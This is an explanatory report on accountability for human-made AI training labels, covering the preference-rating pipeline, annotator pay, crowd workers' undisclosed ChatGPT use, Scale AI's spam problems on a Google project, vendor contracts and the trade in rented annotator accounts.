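# Who is accountable when AI-assisted annotators produce the labels that train AI

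## How human labels reach an AI model and who handles them

Data annotation is the work of attaching human judgements to text, images, audio or video so that developers can use them to train or test a machine-learning system. The result, called a label, may be as small as a box around a bicycle in a street photograph or as long as a legal memo. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, become fluent by training on huge amounts of unlabelled text. The company developing the model (the lab) then uses labels to train it to follow instructions and give answers that people find good. The lab commonly buys these labels from a data vendor such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, which recruits paid workers, called annotators, to produce them.

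AI systems can now do much of an annotator's job, and annotators, vendors and labs all use them for it. A label that a person submitted may therefore contain a model's judgement, and to work out who is accountable for it, we need to know who handled it before it was used in training.

### What annotators produce

The best-known kind of label for chatbots is the preference rating. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and records which is better and by how much. The lab uses many of these ratings to train a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how people would score an answer. It then trains the chatbot to give answers with high predicted scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

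Annotators also write the replies that the chatbot should have given, and the lab trains the chatbot to reproduce them. On some projects, they write out the reasoning as well, step by step, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

A grading rubric is a checklist for scoring answers to one request. For a question about an eviction notice, a lawyer might award points for the correct notice period and deduct points for an invented statute. An AI grader can then apply the checklist to thousands of answers, and the lab can use the points as a reward in training or a score in a test. A mistake in a rubric affects more answers than a mistake in a single rating, because the grader repeats it in every answer it marks.

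Someone other than the annotator reviews the finished label and accepts it, corrects it or sends it back. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an early dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, about 200 annotators in the United States rated chatbot answers. Scale AI put each annotation through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks.

Professionals now do more of the labelling. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes experts who review AI-generated work, show how they approach a problem and evaluate a model's responses.

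### One rating, from instruction to trained model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents a later NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 rated pairs in enough detail to trace a single rating from start to finish.

Each label in the project started with a request that a real user had typed to a chatbot. Two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. An annotator read the guidelines, the conversation so far and both answers, then picked a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. Annotators could also mark both answers as invalid. The project encouraged them to search the web and prohibited them from using language-model tools. Three to five people rated each pair independently, and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied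 the annotators for general, science and coding tasks, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for multilingual tasks.

NVIDIA's team then discarded any pair that an annotator had marked invalid. For each remaining pair, the team kept the three scores that agreed best. If those three lay more than two points apart, it discarded the pair. Otherwise it averaged the three scores and rounded the result. Suppose four annotators give 2, 2, 1 and −2. The team drops the −2, averages the others to 1.67, and rounds the label to 2. The filter removes the −2 whether the fourth annotator was careless or was the only one to spot a false claim in the second answer.

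Inter-annotator agreement in the finished dataset is high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wang and colleagues credit filtering for part of this, so agreement was presumably lower before some labels were filtered out.

Next the label trains the reward model, which is a language model with an added layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two such numbers into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

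P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −m × log P, where P is the probability it assigned to the human choice and m is the strength of the label. A label of 2 therefore counts twice as much as a label of 1. The team excluded pairs whose labels average zero from this step but kept them in the published data.

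From here the reward model scores answers in place of the annotators. The chatbot in training, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3, writes several answers to a request, and the training algorithm makes an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the others. On Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, the chatbot's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0. In practice, nobody could now trace a sentence from that chatbot back to a particular rating.

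### Who sees what, and who pays for what

| Role | What they can usually see | What earns them money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator | The task and its instructions, rarely the client's name | Hours worked or tasks finished |
| Reviewer | The finished label and the instructions, seldom how the annotator arrived at the label | Hours worked or labels checked |
| Data vendor | The client's order, its annotators' identities and timings, on some projects their screens | Data that the lab accepts |
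| Lab | The delivered labels and their effect on its model | The model |
| Later user of the dataset | The published files and documentation | Whatever they build with the data |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. In *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), the journalist Josh Dzieza called the supply chain "deliberately hard to map" and reported that labs demand strict confidentiality from vendors because annotation reveals too much about systems in development. Annotators in Kenya knew their employer only as Remotasks, a website, and did not know that it belonged to Scale AI. Yet their instructions could be very long, and one guide to labelling clothes in photographs had grown to 43 pages.

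A lab sees annotators mainly through what the vendor delivers. In NVIDIA's data, the ratings from Scale AI's annotators cluster around "better", in one direction or the other, while those from Translated's annotators cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues commissioned the data but could only guess at the reason. They suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual requests may simply have been easier.

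Some annotators work for AI labs directly, without a vendor. Two of the four journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* did so. One labelled AI-generated videos for Meta, and the other corrected transcripts and traced factual errors for xAI's chatbot, Grok.

Later users of a dataset have the least contact with the people who made the judgements. NVIDIA published its ratings under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, including commercially. Developers had already added the previous edition, HelpSteer2, to two other collections, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, which combine human labels with labels from language models. Anyone who downloads either collection relies on several organisations' choices about hiring, instructions and filters.

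### The size of the workforce and its pay

Nobody has a good count of annotators worldwide. In 2023 Dzieza found no detailed estimate, only a Google Research paper that put the number in the "millions". Figures for single companies are firmer. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), up from over $1.5 million in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Scale AI claims a pool of more than 700,000 graduates, though a pool includes available people who may have no work that week.

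Advertised pay is high but varies widely, even within a field. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) reports a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, across 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. Recruiters offer up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys and $170 to some physicists, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, a smaller firm.

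Mercor's $4 million works out at about $133 per contractor per day, which is less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median week of 29 paid hours, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The union ran the survey with an advocacy group, and the sample was small for such a mixed workforce. The gap between $15 and $50 therefore probably reflects different kinds of worker as well as the difference between advertised pay and actual earnings. Pay in poorer countries is far lower. Kenyan annotators told Dzieza in 2023 that they made $1 to $3 an hour. In a May 2024 open letter quoted in Privacy International's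 *Humans in the AI loop*, 97 data workers in Nairobi said they earned under $2 an hour.

Projects also end without much warning. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes that seven projects on four platforms hired and fired her between February and April 2026 (essay excerpted in Longreads, 2026).

The union's survey also found that more than half of workers with a set time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Workers who are short of time or training can use a chatbot to complete the task.

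### Where AI enters the chain

Sanctioned assistance is AI help that the lab or vendor supplies or permits. For example, a model might outline the cars in a photograph and leave the annotator to fix any bad outlines. The company chose the tool and can measure how often the tool makes mistakes.

Undisclosed assistance is AI help that an annotator uses without telling the buyer. An annotator on the NVIDIA project who pasted both answers into ChatGPT and copied its choice would have broken an explicit rule. Without such a rule, the help would still be undisclosed, and the buyer would be equally mistaken about what it had bought. In 2026, contractors on OpenAI projects lost their work over AI use.

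AI checking of human work reverses the roles, with a person making the label and a model inspecting it for mistakes or for signs that another model wrote it. The checking model may write none of the label, but its output can determine whether the label is kept and whether the annotator stays on the project.

All of this differs from giving the whole job to a machine, as the UltraFeedback team did in 2023 when it used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, instead of human annotators. Wang and colleagues list three drawbacks: GPT-4 picked the better answer only 86% of the time on a standard test, it tends to favour its own answers and those of models with similar training, and OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use of the results. An annotator who copied GPT-4's choices would also bring the first two defects into a dataset, and the buyer, having paid for human judgement, would have less reason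 to look for them.

People also make mistakes when they work without AI. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites research in which AI annotators could prevent errors caused by fatigue or inattention, as well as warnings that they could displace human perspectives. It also notes that managers often see annotators as adversaries trying to get paid for low-effort work. An annotator with such a manager has little reason to disclose using a chatbot.

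### What it means to be accountable for a label

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. An actor is accountable to a forum, such as a regulator, client or journalist, when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct, face the forum's judgement and possibly suffer sanctions. Any claim about accountability therefore has to specify who owes what to whom, and under what circumstances.

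Accountability for a label can be divided into three obligations. The first is to explain the label. The short justifications on the NVIDIA project do this, provided that the annotator wrote them. The second is to correct the label. A reviewer can do so before delivery and a lab can delete a bad label later, but a model that has already trained on it keeps the effect until someone retrains the model. The third is legal liability, which means owing damages or some other remedy for harm the label causes. Liability depends on contracts and on employment status, since most annotators work as independent contractors. It can also be lost as the data passes from one party to another. NVIDIA's licence, a standard Creative Commons one, offers the data as it is and disclaims warranties, so a later user who trains on a bad label will usually have no claim against NVIDIA.

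These obligations can fall on different people, and sometimes on nobody. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described one reason, which she called the problem of many hands. When several actors together cause an outcome, it is hard to attribute moral responsibility to any of them. On the account of blame that Nissenbaum drew on, a person is to blame only if they both caused the harm and were at fault. Many annotation errors have several causes and nobody clearly at fault. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study, one participant said that instructions are "incomplete or altered" by the time they reach annotators, and another said that teams convey details in meetings and then forget them. Suppose a carmaker wants people who are pushing bicycles to count as pedestrians. A manager mentions this in a call, but the vendor's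 written guide omits it. Annotators following the guide mark these people as cyclists, and reviewers approve the labels because they check them against the same guide.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account of accidents in automated systems, the human operator nearest to the failure takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. For example, a data-labelling vendor might install a model that fills in labels in advance and give annotators eight seconds to approve each one. A wrong label gets through and the client complains. The vendor's log shows which annotator clicked "approve", but not who chose the model or set the time limit, and the vendor drops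 that annotator.

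## Crowd workers who used ChatGPT to write summaries, 2023

In June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical research. They then tried to work out how many of the summaries a chatbot had written. Mechanical Turk is an open marketplace for small online jobs. A requester posts a task and a price, and any worker who meets the requester's conditions can take it.

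### Forty-six summaries

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West reused a task from 2019, when Horta Ribeiro, West and a colleague had asked crowd workers to condense abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The earlier study was about how a message loses information as people pass it on, so it needed human writing. The team also still had the summaries from that study, which predated ChatGPT.

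In the new version, workers read one of 16 abstracts and wrote a summary of at least 100 words for $1. The researchers estimated that this would take four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. The instructions warned that some summaries would be checked but did not mention AI, so workers who used ChatGPT did not break them. Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries, and removing two duplicates left 46.

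Ready-made AI-text detectors did badly on this material. The commercial detector GPTZero identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier. They used the 16 abstracts and 128 of the summaries from 2019 as human examples, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions the workers received as machine examples. The classifier was about 99% accurate on summaries held back from training, and 97% accurate when the underlying abstracts were also held back.

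The classifier gives each summary a probability that ChatGPT wrote it, and the researchers had to choose a threshold for counting a summary as AI-written. With a threshold of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) counted as AI-written. With a threshold of 98%, 15 did (33%). The range in the study's estimate, 33–46%, reflects only this choice of threshold. The sampling error is larger because there were so few summaries. The 95% confidence intervals run from 31% to 61% at the 50% threshold and from 20% to 45% at the 98% threshold.

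The task page also logged keystrokes, copying and pasting, none of which the classifier used. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries. Pasting alone is weak evidence of ChatGPT use, because many workers pasted phrases or whole abstracts from the source and rearranged them. But all 15 summaries above the stricter threshold involved pasting, and the classifier judged all five fully typed summaries to be human-written. In 13 of the pasted summaries, the longest stretch of text shared with the abstract came to less than 10% of the abstract, and the classifier had flagged 10 of these. Most of the pasted text in those 10 presumably came from somewhere else, most likely ChatGPT.

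Five typed summaries are a weak test of whether the classifier mistakes human writing for ChatGPT's. A classifier that wrongly flagged a fifth of all human summaries would still get all five right about a third of the time. The choice of task matters more, because summarizing is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, and the instructions work as a prompt without any changes. Veselovsky and colleagues were unsure whether the result would apply to tasks that are hard for language models.

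### Asking workers not to use AI

In July 2023 a larger team repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for academic research. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) first estimated how many workers used AI when nobody told them not to. Three ways of counting, applied to more than 160 summaries, gave 33.3%, 35.2% and 35.4%, while GPTZero gave 28.5%. Two of the six authors worked for Prolific, which presumably had an interest in a lower estimate.

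The team then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine groups. Some got no request about AI, some got an indirect one (to summarize "in your own words"), and some got a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring for it. The team also either left the page alone, showed the abstract as an image so that workers could not copy it, or disabled copying and pasting. The classifier's estimates of AI use were:

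| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each group had only about 80 workers, so small differences between groups mean little. Across the whole experiment, the direct request and both obstacles each reduced AI use by a statistically significant amount, but the indirect request did not. About one worker in six still used AI under the strictest combinations.

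Afterwards, the researchers asked the workers whether they had used AI and promised that the answer would not affect their pay or accounts. Among workers who faced no obstacles to using AI, 15.8% of those who had not been asked to avoid it said they had used it, compared with 3.0% of those told not to. The classifier's estimate of AI use in the same two groups fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%, so the instruction may have discouraged admissions more than AI use. This interpretation is tentative, because among workers who could not copy and paste, admissions were higher in the group told not to use AI (9.1%) than in the group given no request (4.9%).

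The workers had little to fear from answering truthfully, but of the 31 who showed near-certain signs of using AI, such as finishing impossibly fast, only 11 admitted it.

According to the journal version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), directly asking workers not to use AI also lowered their summaries' retention of essential keywords by 5.8%. The researchers had marked these keywords in each abstract, covering who took part in the medical study, what treatment they received and what happened to them. Summaries that the classifier labeled AI-written kept 40.1% of the keywords, and those it labeled human-written kept 31.2%. The result of the request was similar among summaries labeled human-written, so the loss of AI help cannot fully explain the drop. The researchers suggest that workers who were asked not to use AI also became reluctant to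 copy phrases from the abstract, which is an easy way to keep its keywords.

The AI-written summaries were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27.1% for the human ones. A buyer who only wants the main facts of each paper might therefore do better with AI, but one paying for variety in how people write would lose it. For this reason, the team warns against equating AI use with cheating.

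### Estimates since 2023

Later estimates range from under 10% to over 80%, partly because they measure different things. In Zhang, Xu and Alvero's *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), 34% of participants said they had used language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. Zulkey's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024) reports that the same survey covered about 800 Prolific users, fewer than 10% of whom said they used the models very frequently. The share of answers written with AI is therefore probably well below 34%.

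In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to look for AI-written answers in seven surveys. It flagged an average of 6.16% of answers in the four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 30.55% in the three from 2023 and 2024. If the rate of false alarms stayed the same and the model missed no AI-written answers, about 26% of the later answers were AI-written. If it missed some, the share would be higher. But the estimate depends heavily on the detector, since GPT-4 flagged 42% of the answers from 2021.

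Rates of copying and pasting give a rough upper limit on AI use. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. In the main study, which blocked pasting and added checks for bots, 4.7% tried to copy or paste. Some of the 45% may have copied or pasted for innocent reasons, and some of the people who stopped pasting may have found another way to use AI.

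Suspected AI use differed most between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted at least once per open-ended question. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure is four participants. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. The researchers had no independent proof of who had used AI, and the survey differs too much from the EPFL task to show a trend since 2023.

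When Xu and Malkin asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four to zero, too small a change to rule out chance. When they disabled copy and paste for a group on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or an unrelated reply, and at least 27.5% may still have used AI. Some had apparently disabled the page's monitoring code.

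### When undisclosed AI use pays

A worker who writes the EPFL summaries by hand earns $1 every four minutes, or $15 an hour. Suppose AI cuts the time to one minute. The worker can now earn $60 an hour. If the buyer detects a share d of AI-written summaries and refuses to pay for them, the hourly income becomes:

$60 × (1 − d)

This equals $15 an hour, the wage for writing by hand, when the detection rate d is 75%. At any lower rate, using AI pays better. If a buyer caught half of the AI-written summaries, the worker would still earn $30 an hour, twice what writing by hand pays.

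The one-minute figure is an assumption, and measured savings are much smaller. In the Prolific experiment, workers who admitted using AI spent 21.9% less time on the task than those who did not. That saving on a four-minute summary would raise pay from $15 to about $19 an hour, but using AI would lower average hourly pay if the buyer detected more than 21.9% of cases. Xu and Malkin found no time saving. Their suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some people may use AI to save effort, or leave a survey open while they do something else.

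The $60 also depends on a steady supply of tasks, which many data workers in the Communications Workers of America survey did not have. If only 100 summaries are available, the worker can earn at most $100 with or without AI, and the benefit of AI is the five hours it saves. If the worker values that time at $5 an hour, it is worth $25, and a detection rate above 25% cancels the gain.

A possible account ban changes the calculation far more. Let L be the future income, in dollars, that a worker loses after being caught. With plenty of tasks available, an AI-written summary brings in (1 − d) − d × L dollars per minute on average, compared with $0.25 per minute for writing by hand. The two are equal when:

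d = 0.75 / (1 + L)

If a worker caught using AI loses $10 of later work from the same buyer, using AI stops being profitable at a detection rate of 6.8% instead of 75%. The median worker in the union's survey earned $435 a week. A ban that cost a worker that much would lower the threshold to 0.17%, or about one summary in 580.

In practice, researchers punish AI use inconsistently. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed AI use. Of the 44, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers, seven withheld payment and 13 took no action against the workers. A worker also loses much less by being blocked by one researcher than by losing their account. Even so, if only 39% of detections led to the loss of a week's income, the threshold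 would still be only 0.44%.

The formula that makes bans look like an inexpensive deterrent assumes that nobody gets banned by mistake, but AI-text detectors remain unreliable. GPT-3.5 had a 6.16% false-alarm rate on the surveys from 2021. If a platform used a detector with that rate and banned workers after a single flag, an honest worker would last about 16 summaries on average, or roughly an hour. The buyer would benefit from the deterrent, while honest workers would lose work because of the detector's mistakes.

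### The claim that ChatGPT labels better than crowd workers

Buyers of labels had their own reason to use AI. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions for labeling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The labels covered such things as whether a text concerned content moderation and what position it took on it. The researchers counted a label as correct if it matched one that two trained human annotators had agreed on. ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. ChatGPT cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

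A worker who secretly submitted ChatGPT's labels could keep nearly all of the payment, and the buyer would pay thirty times the machine price for what it believed was human judgement. That probably did not happen much in this study, since widespread copying would have brought the crowd's accuracy closer to ChatGPT's.

Two runs of ChatGPT also gave the same label 91% or 97% of the time, depending on the setting, compared with 56% for two crowd workers and 79% for two trained annotators. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two runs of one model are likely to share mistakes that two people could catch in each other's work. ChatGPT was only 59% accurate at deciding whether tweets from 2023 were relevant to content moderation. Current systems far surpass the model tested, GPT-3.5, so the commercial case for replacing crowd workers on simple sorting tasks has become stronger.

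Turkopticon, a group of Mechanical Turk workers that grew out of a website for reviewing requesters, responded to the first draft of the study in April 2023 with *Beware the Hype*. The group objected that the draft covered only tweets and had not been peer-reviewed. The version published that July had been peer-reviewed and also covered news articles. Adding news articles only partly answered the first objection, because sorting short texts is still a small part of annotation.

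The group also argued that "There is no ChatGPT without human workers", because people check and correct what such models produce. The study's method partly supports this, since trained annotators supplied the correct answers. That is a reason to keep some skilled annotators, but it does not show that a buyer needs a crowd to label every tweet.

Turkopticon's complaint about blame has held up better. It wrote that requesters often mistake workers for bots or call them unskilled when the task's design is at fault. In the Prolific survey that Zulkey describes, many who used AI said they did so when the instructions were unclear. A requester who rejects AI-written answers may therefore be punishing workers for a problem that its own instructions helped cause.

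## Scale AI's work for Google, 2023 to 2024

The researchers who bought summaries on Mechanical Turk and Prolific could read them all. Labs buy far more labels, mostly through data vendors. Scale AI's work on Google's chatbot Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, is one of the few cases where a vendor's internal documents have become public.

### The Bulba Experts project

In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal Scale AI documents about "Bulba Experts", a program that produced training data for Google. Bulba was a code name for Bard. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes the report, and ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes parts of it.

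The plan was to staff the program with experts in the relevant fields, and the work often called for an advanced degree. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved annotators' work, told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified that annotators had them. A former contributor said of the company's security, "They had no authentication at the beginning."

Between March 2023 and April 2024, people whom Scale AI called spammers flooded the program. The documents list "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes" as spam. The "thought processes" were probably the step-by-step reasoning that annotators write for a chatbot to imitate. Gibberish is easy to spot, but reasoning copied from ChatGPT reads well, so a reviewer needs to know the subject to tell whether it is correct. Even a reviewer who knows the subject may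 not be able to tell whether the annotator wrote it.

Former contractors said that many spammers got paid because supervisors could not catch them all. The queue manager recalled that the team assigning annotators to projects once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Some people Scale AI removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Scale AI advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector. ZeroGPT is a different product from GPTZero, which did badly in the EPFL team's test. In memos and guidelines, the company also told staff to turn away or remove annotators from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This rule excluded honest annotators in those countries however good their work was, and a spammer could evade it in minutes with a VPN.

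### What outsiders can check

A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam "before anything goes to customers". The spokesperson disputed what the documents showed but did not call them fake.

The spokesperson and the former contractors could both be right, because Scale AI could have paid spammers and then deleted their labels. The effect on Google's models depends on how much spam remained after the checks. Suppose 20% of submissions are spam and the checks remove 90% of it without removing any good labels. Spam then makes up 2.4% of what the client receives. If the checks remove only half of the spam, it makes up 11%. Scale AI has published neither the amount of spam nor the proportion it caught, so outsiders cannot calculate the real figure.

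Google could have estimated the share of bad labels by having trusted experts redo a sample, but the public cannot estimate it from the finished product. Landymore wonders whether the spam explains mistakes in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, but offers no evidence that these labels trained that product. Google's break with Scale AI in June 2025 is also weak evidence of bad labels, since it followed Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion.

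ArnoldIT, a technology blog, blames Google's managers for choosing to rely on Scale AI and then not supervising it closely. Google may have run checks it never disclosed, but the criticism is fair in one respect, because Google was the only party outside Scale AI that could have insisted on seeing more.

Scale AI kept records about its annotators, but not always securely. Business Insider found that the company ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed 85 documents, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google's projects, and found spreadsheets that marked some workers as "cheating". Anyone with the link could also edit some of the files. If those included a spreadsheet with such accusations, an accused annotator might never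 learn who had made the entry.

### Why a vendor might deliver bad labels

Sacra's investment research piece *Scale Must Cannibalize Its Labeling Business* describes Scale AI's core business as usage-priced labeling, with gross margins above 50% and an organization built to keep a large workforce busy. A vendor with this model earns more by delivering more labels. To fill a big order, it must hire many annotators quickly, and every check on a recruit slows hiring. Reviewing labels makes each one more expensive, including the good ones. Some annotators also have their own reasons to use AI secretly, and the client sees only the finished labels.

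Suppose a client orders 1,000 labels at $10 each, and 10% of the vendor's labels are bad. An extra round of review would reduce that to 2% and cost $1 per label, or $1,000. If the client never checks the labels, the vendor loses the $1,000. If the client finds every bad label and refuses to pay for it, the review prevents 80 refusals and saves the vendor $800, which is still less than the review costs.

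Suppose the client checks 50 labels at random and pays nothing for the batch if three or more are bad. The chance of refusal is 89% without the extra review and 8% with it. The review costs $1,000 and now saves the vendor about $8,100 on average.

This only works if the client can recognize a bad label. Suppose the bad labels are fluent but faulty reasoning from ChatGPT, and the client's staff notice only one in ten. Without the extra review, the chance of refusal is then only 1.4%, so the review saves the vendor only about $140. Spot checks therefore give a vendor little reason to remove convincing AI text, even though they give it a strong reason to remove gibberish.

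These figures are invented, and they leave out some reasons for a vendor to care about quality. A vendor that pays spammers and then deletes their work wastes money. It may also lose a large client if the client's models improve less with the vendor's labels than with a competitor's. But a lab that mixes labels from several vendors may struggle to tell whose labels caused a problem.

### What a contract can change

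The terms Google and Scale AI agreed to for Bulba are not public. But both companies publish standard contracts, which show how differently a vendor and a buyer divide the risk.

Under the *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024), Scale AI supplies its output "as is" and does not promise that it is accurate. The customer is responsible for deciding whether the labels suit its product. Scale AI limits its total liability to six months' fees and excludes losses from "any data inaccuracy". The contract is confidential by default, so a customer on these terms could not freely publish what it had agreed to.

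Scale AI's *[Legacy] Scale Product Terms* (2023) were in force from January 2023 to February 2024, which covers most of the Bulba period. In them, Scale AI told customers of an on-demand labeling service that it "cannot control the quality of Output for Tasks" and was not responsible for what its remote workers did. Scale AI's *Scale Product Terms* (2025) include neither that clause nor the service, but the broad disclaimer in the 2024 agreement has much the same effect.

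Google's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2022), its contract for suppliers, puts most of the risk on the vendor. Google has ten business days to inspect a delivery and can reject work that falls short of the specification. It can then have the vendor redo the work for free or refuse to pay. If Google does nothing in that time, it has accepted the work, but the vendor's warranties still apply. The vendor is responsible for the acts and omissions of the people it uses. The *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) keeps these terms.

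One of the warranties is directly relevant to Bulba: "All Personnel performing Services have the requisite skills, experience, and qualifications." A vendor that put unqualified people on an expert project would break this promise even if it deleted every bad label before delivery. Scale AI told Inc. that it had removed the spam, but that would not be a defense to a claim under this warranty.

Google probably did not use this contract unchanged. The contract requires vendors to use their own employees unless the order expressly allows otherwise, and Scale AI's annotators were independent contractors. Scale AI's standard terms do not apply where a customer has signed a separate agreement for the service, and Google (2024) makes a similar exception in its purchase-order terms. The Bulba contract may therefore have included the warranty on qualifications, or the two companies may have agreed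 to leave it out.

Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021), from another large data vendor, falls between the two. The customer has five business days to request revisions, and making "productive use" of the labels, which presumably includes training a model on them, counts as accepting them. Appen warrants for 90 days that its work meets generally accepted industry standards. If the work falls short, the customer's only remedy is to have Appen redo it or, if Appen cannot, to get a refund. A lab that finds the problem after training could recover the price of the labels but not the cost of retraining the model.

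Requiring a vendor to redo bad labels for free would make them more expensive for the vendor, but the new labels would not necessarily be good. If the same annotators redo the job with the same chatbot, the client may get the same mistakes in different words. The contract could require different annotators to redo the work.

A client also needs a way to find AI-written labels that look fine. A right to audit the vendor would help, because the client could examine how the vendor made the labels. A general purchasing clause on Law Insider, a database of contract language, lets a buyer "audit re-performed Services", but this covers only work the supplier has already had to redo. A more useful clause for annotation would let the client see proof of annotators' qualifications, sample the labels itself before the vendor filters them, and inspect the logs of how annotators entered their text. A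 vendor would charge more for these terms, and a lab in a hurry might prefer the cheaper contract.

### Verified accounts for sale

Proof of qualifications is useful only if the qualified person does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a trade in accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for training chatbots. To open an account, a worker submits an address, a phone number, an identity document and tax details. Outlier pays according to local rates, so accounts from richer countries are worth more.

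An account owner can pass the identity check and then hand the login to someone abroad, known as a tasker, who does the work for a share of the pay. The tasker connects through a residential proxy, which makes the traffic appear to come from a home in the owner's country and is harder to detect than an ordinary VPN. One tasker in Kenya told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that the owner of a Canadian account paid 50% of the earnings. Another showed them images of work on an Italian account, with dates and project names.

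It is hard to say how common the trade in accounts is. One dealer claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work, but dealers have a reason to exaggerate, and some are swindlers. When the reporters tried to buy an account, they paid $100 and received only a demand for another $50. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, according to an excerpt in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. Outlier does catch some of these accounts. A man who managed a team of taskers complained that it had blocked 40 of his.

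Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work. The trade in rented accounts can exist despite this requirement, because the real owner of a rented account passes the check.

Blocking whole countries may have increased demand for these accounts. When the reporters advertised for taskers, one man in India offered them an account instead. The six other people they spoke to were all from Kenya, where Remotasks had closed its operations in March 2024. AlgorithmWatch suggests that Remotasks' history there may explain why so many taskers are Kenyan. Six people is a small sample, but experienced annotators who can no longer open an account have a reason to rent one.

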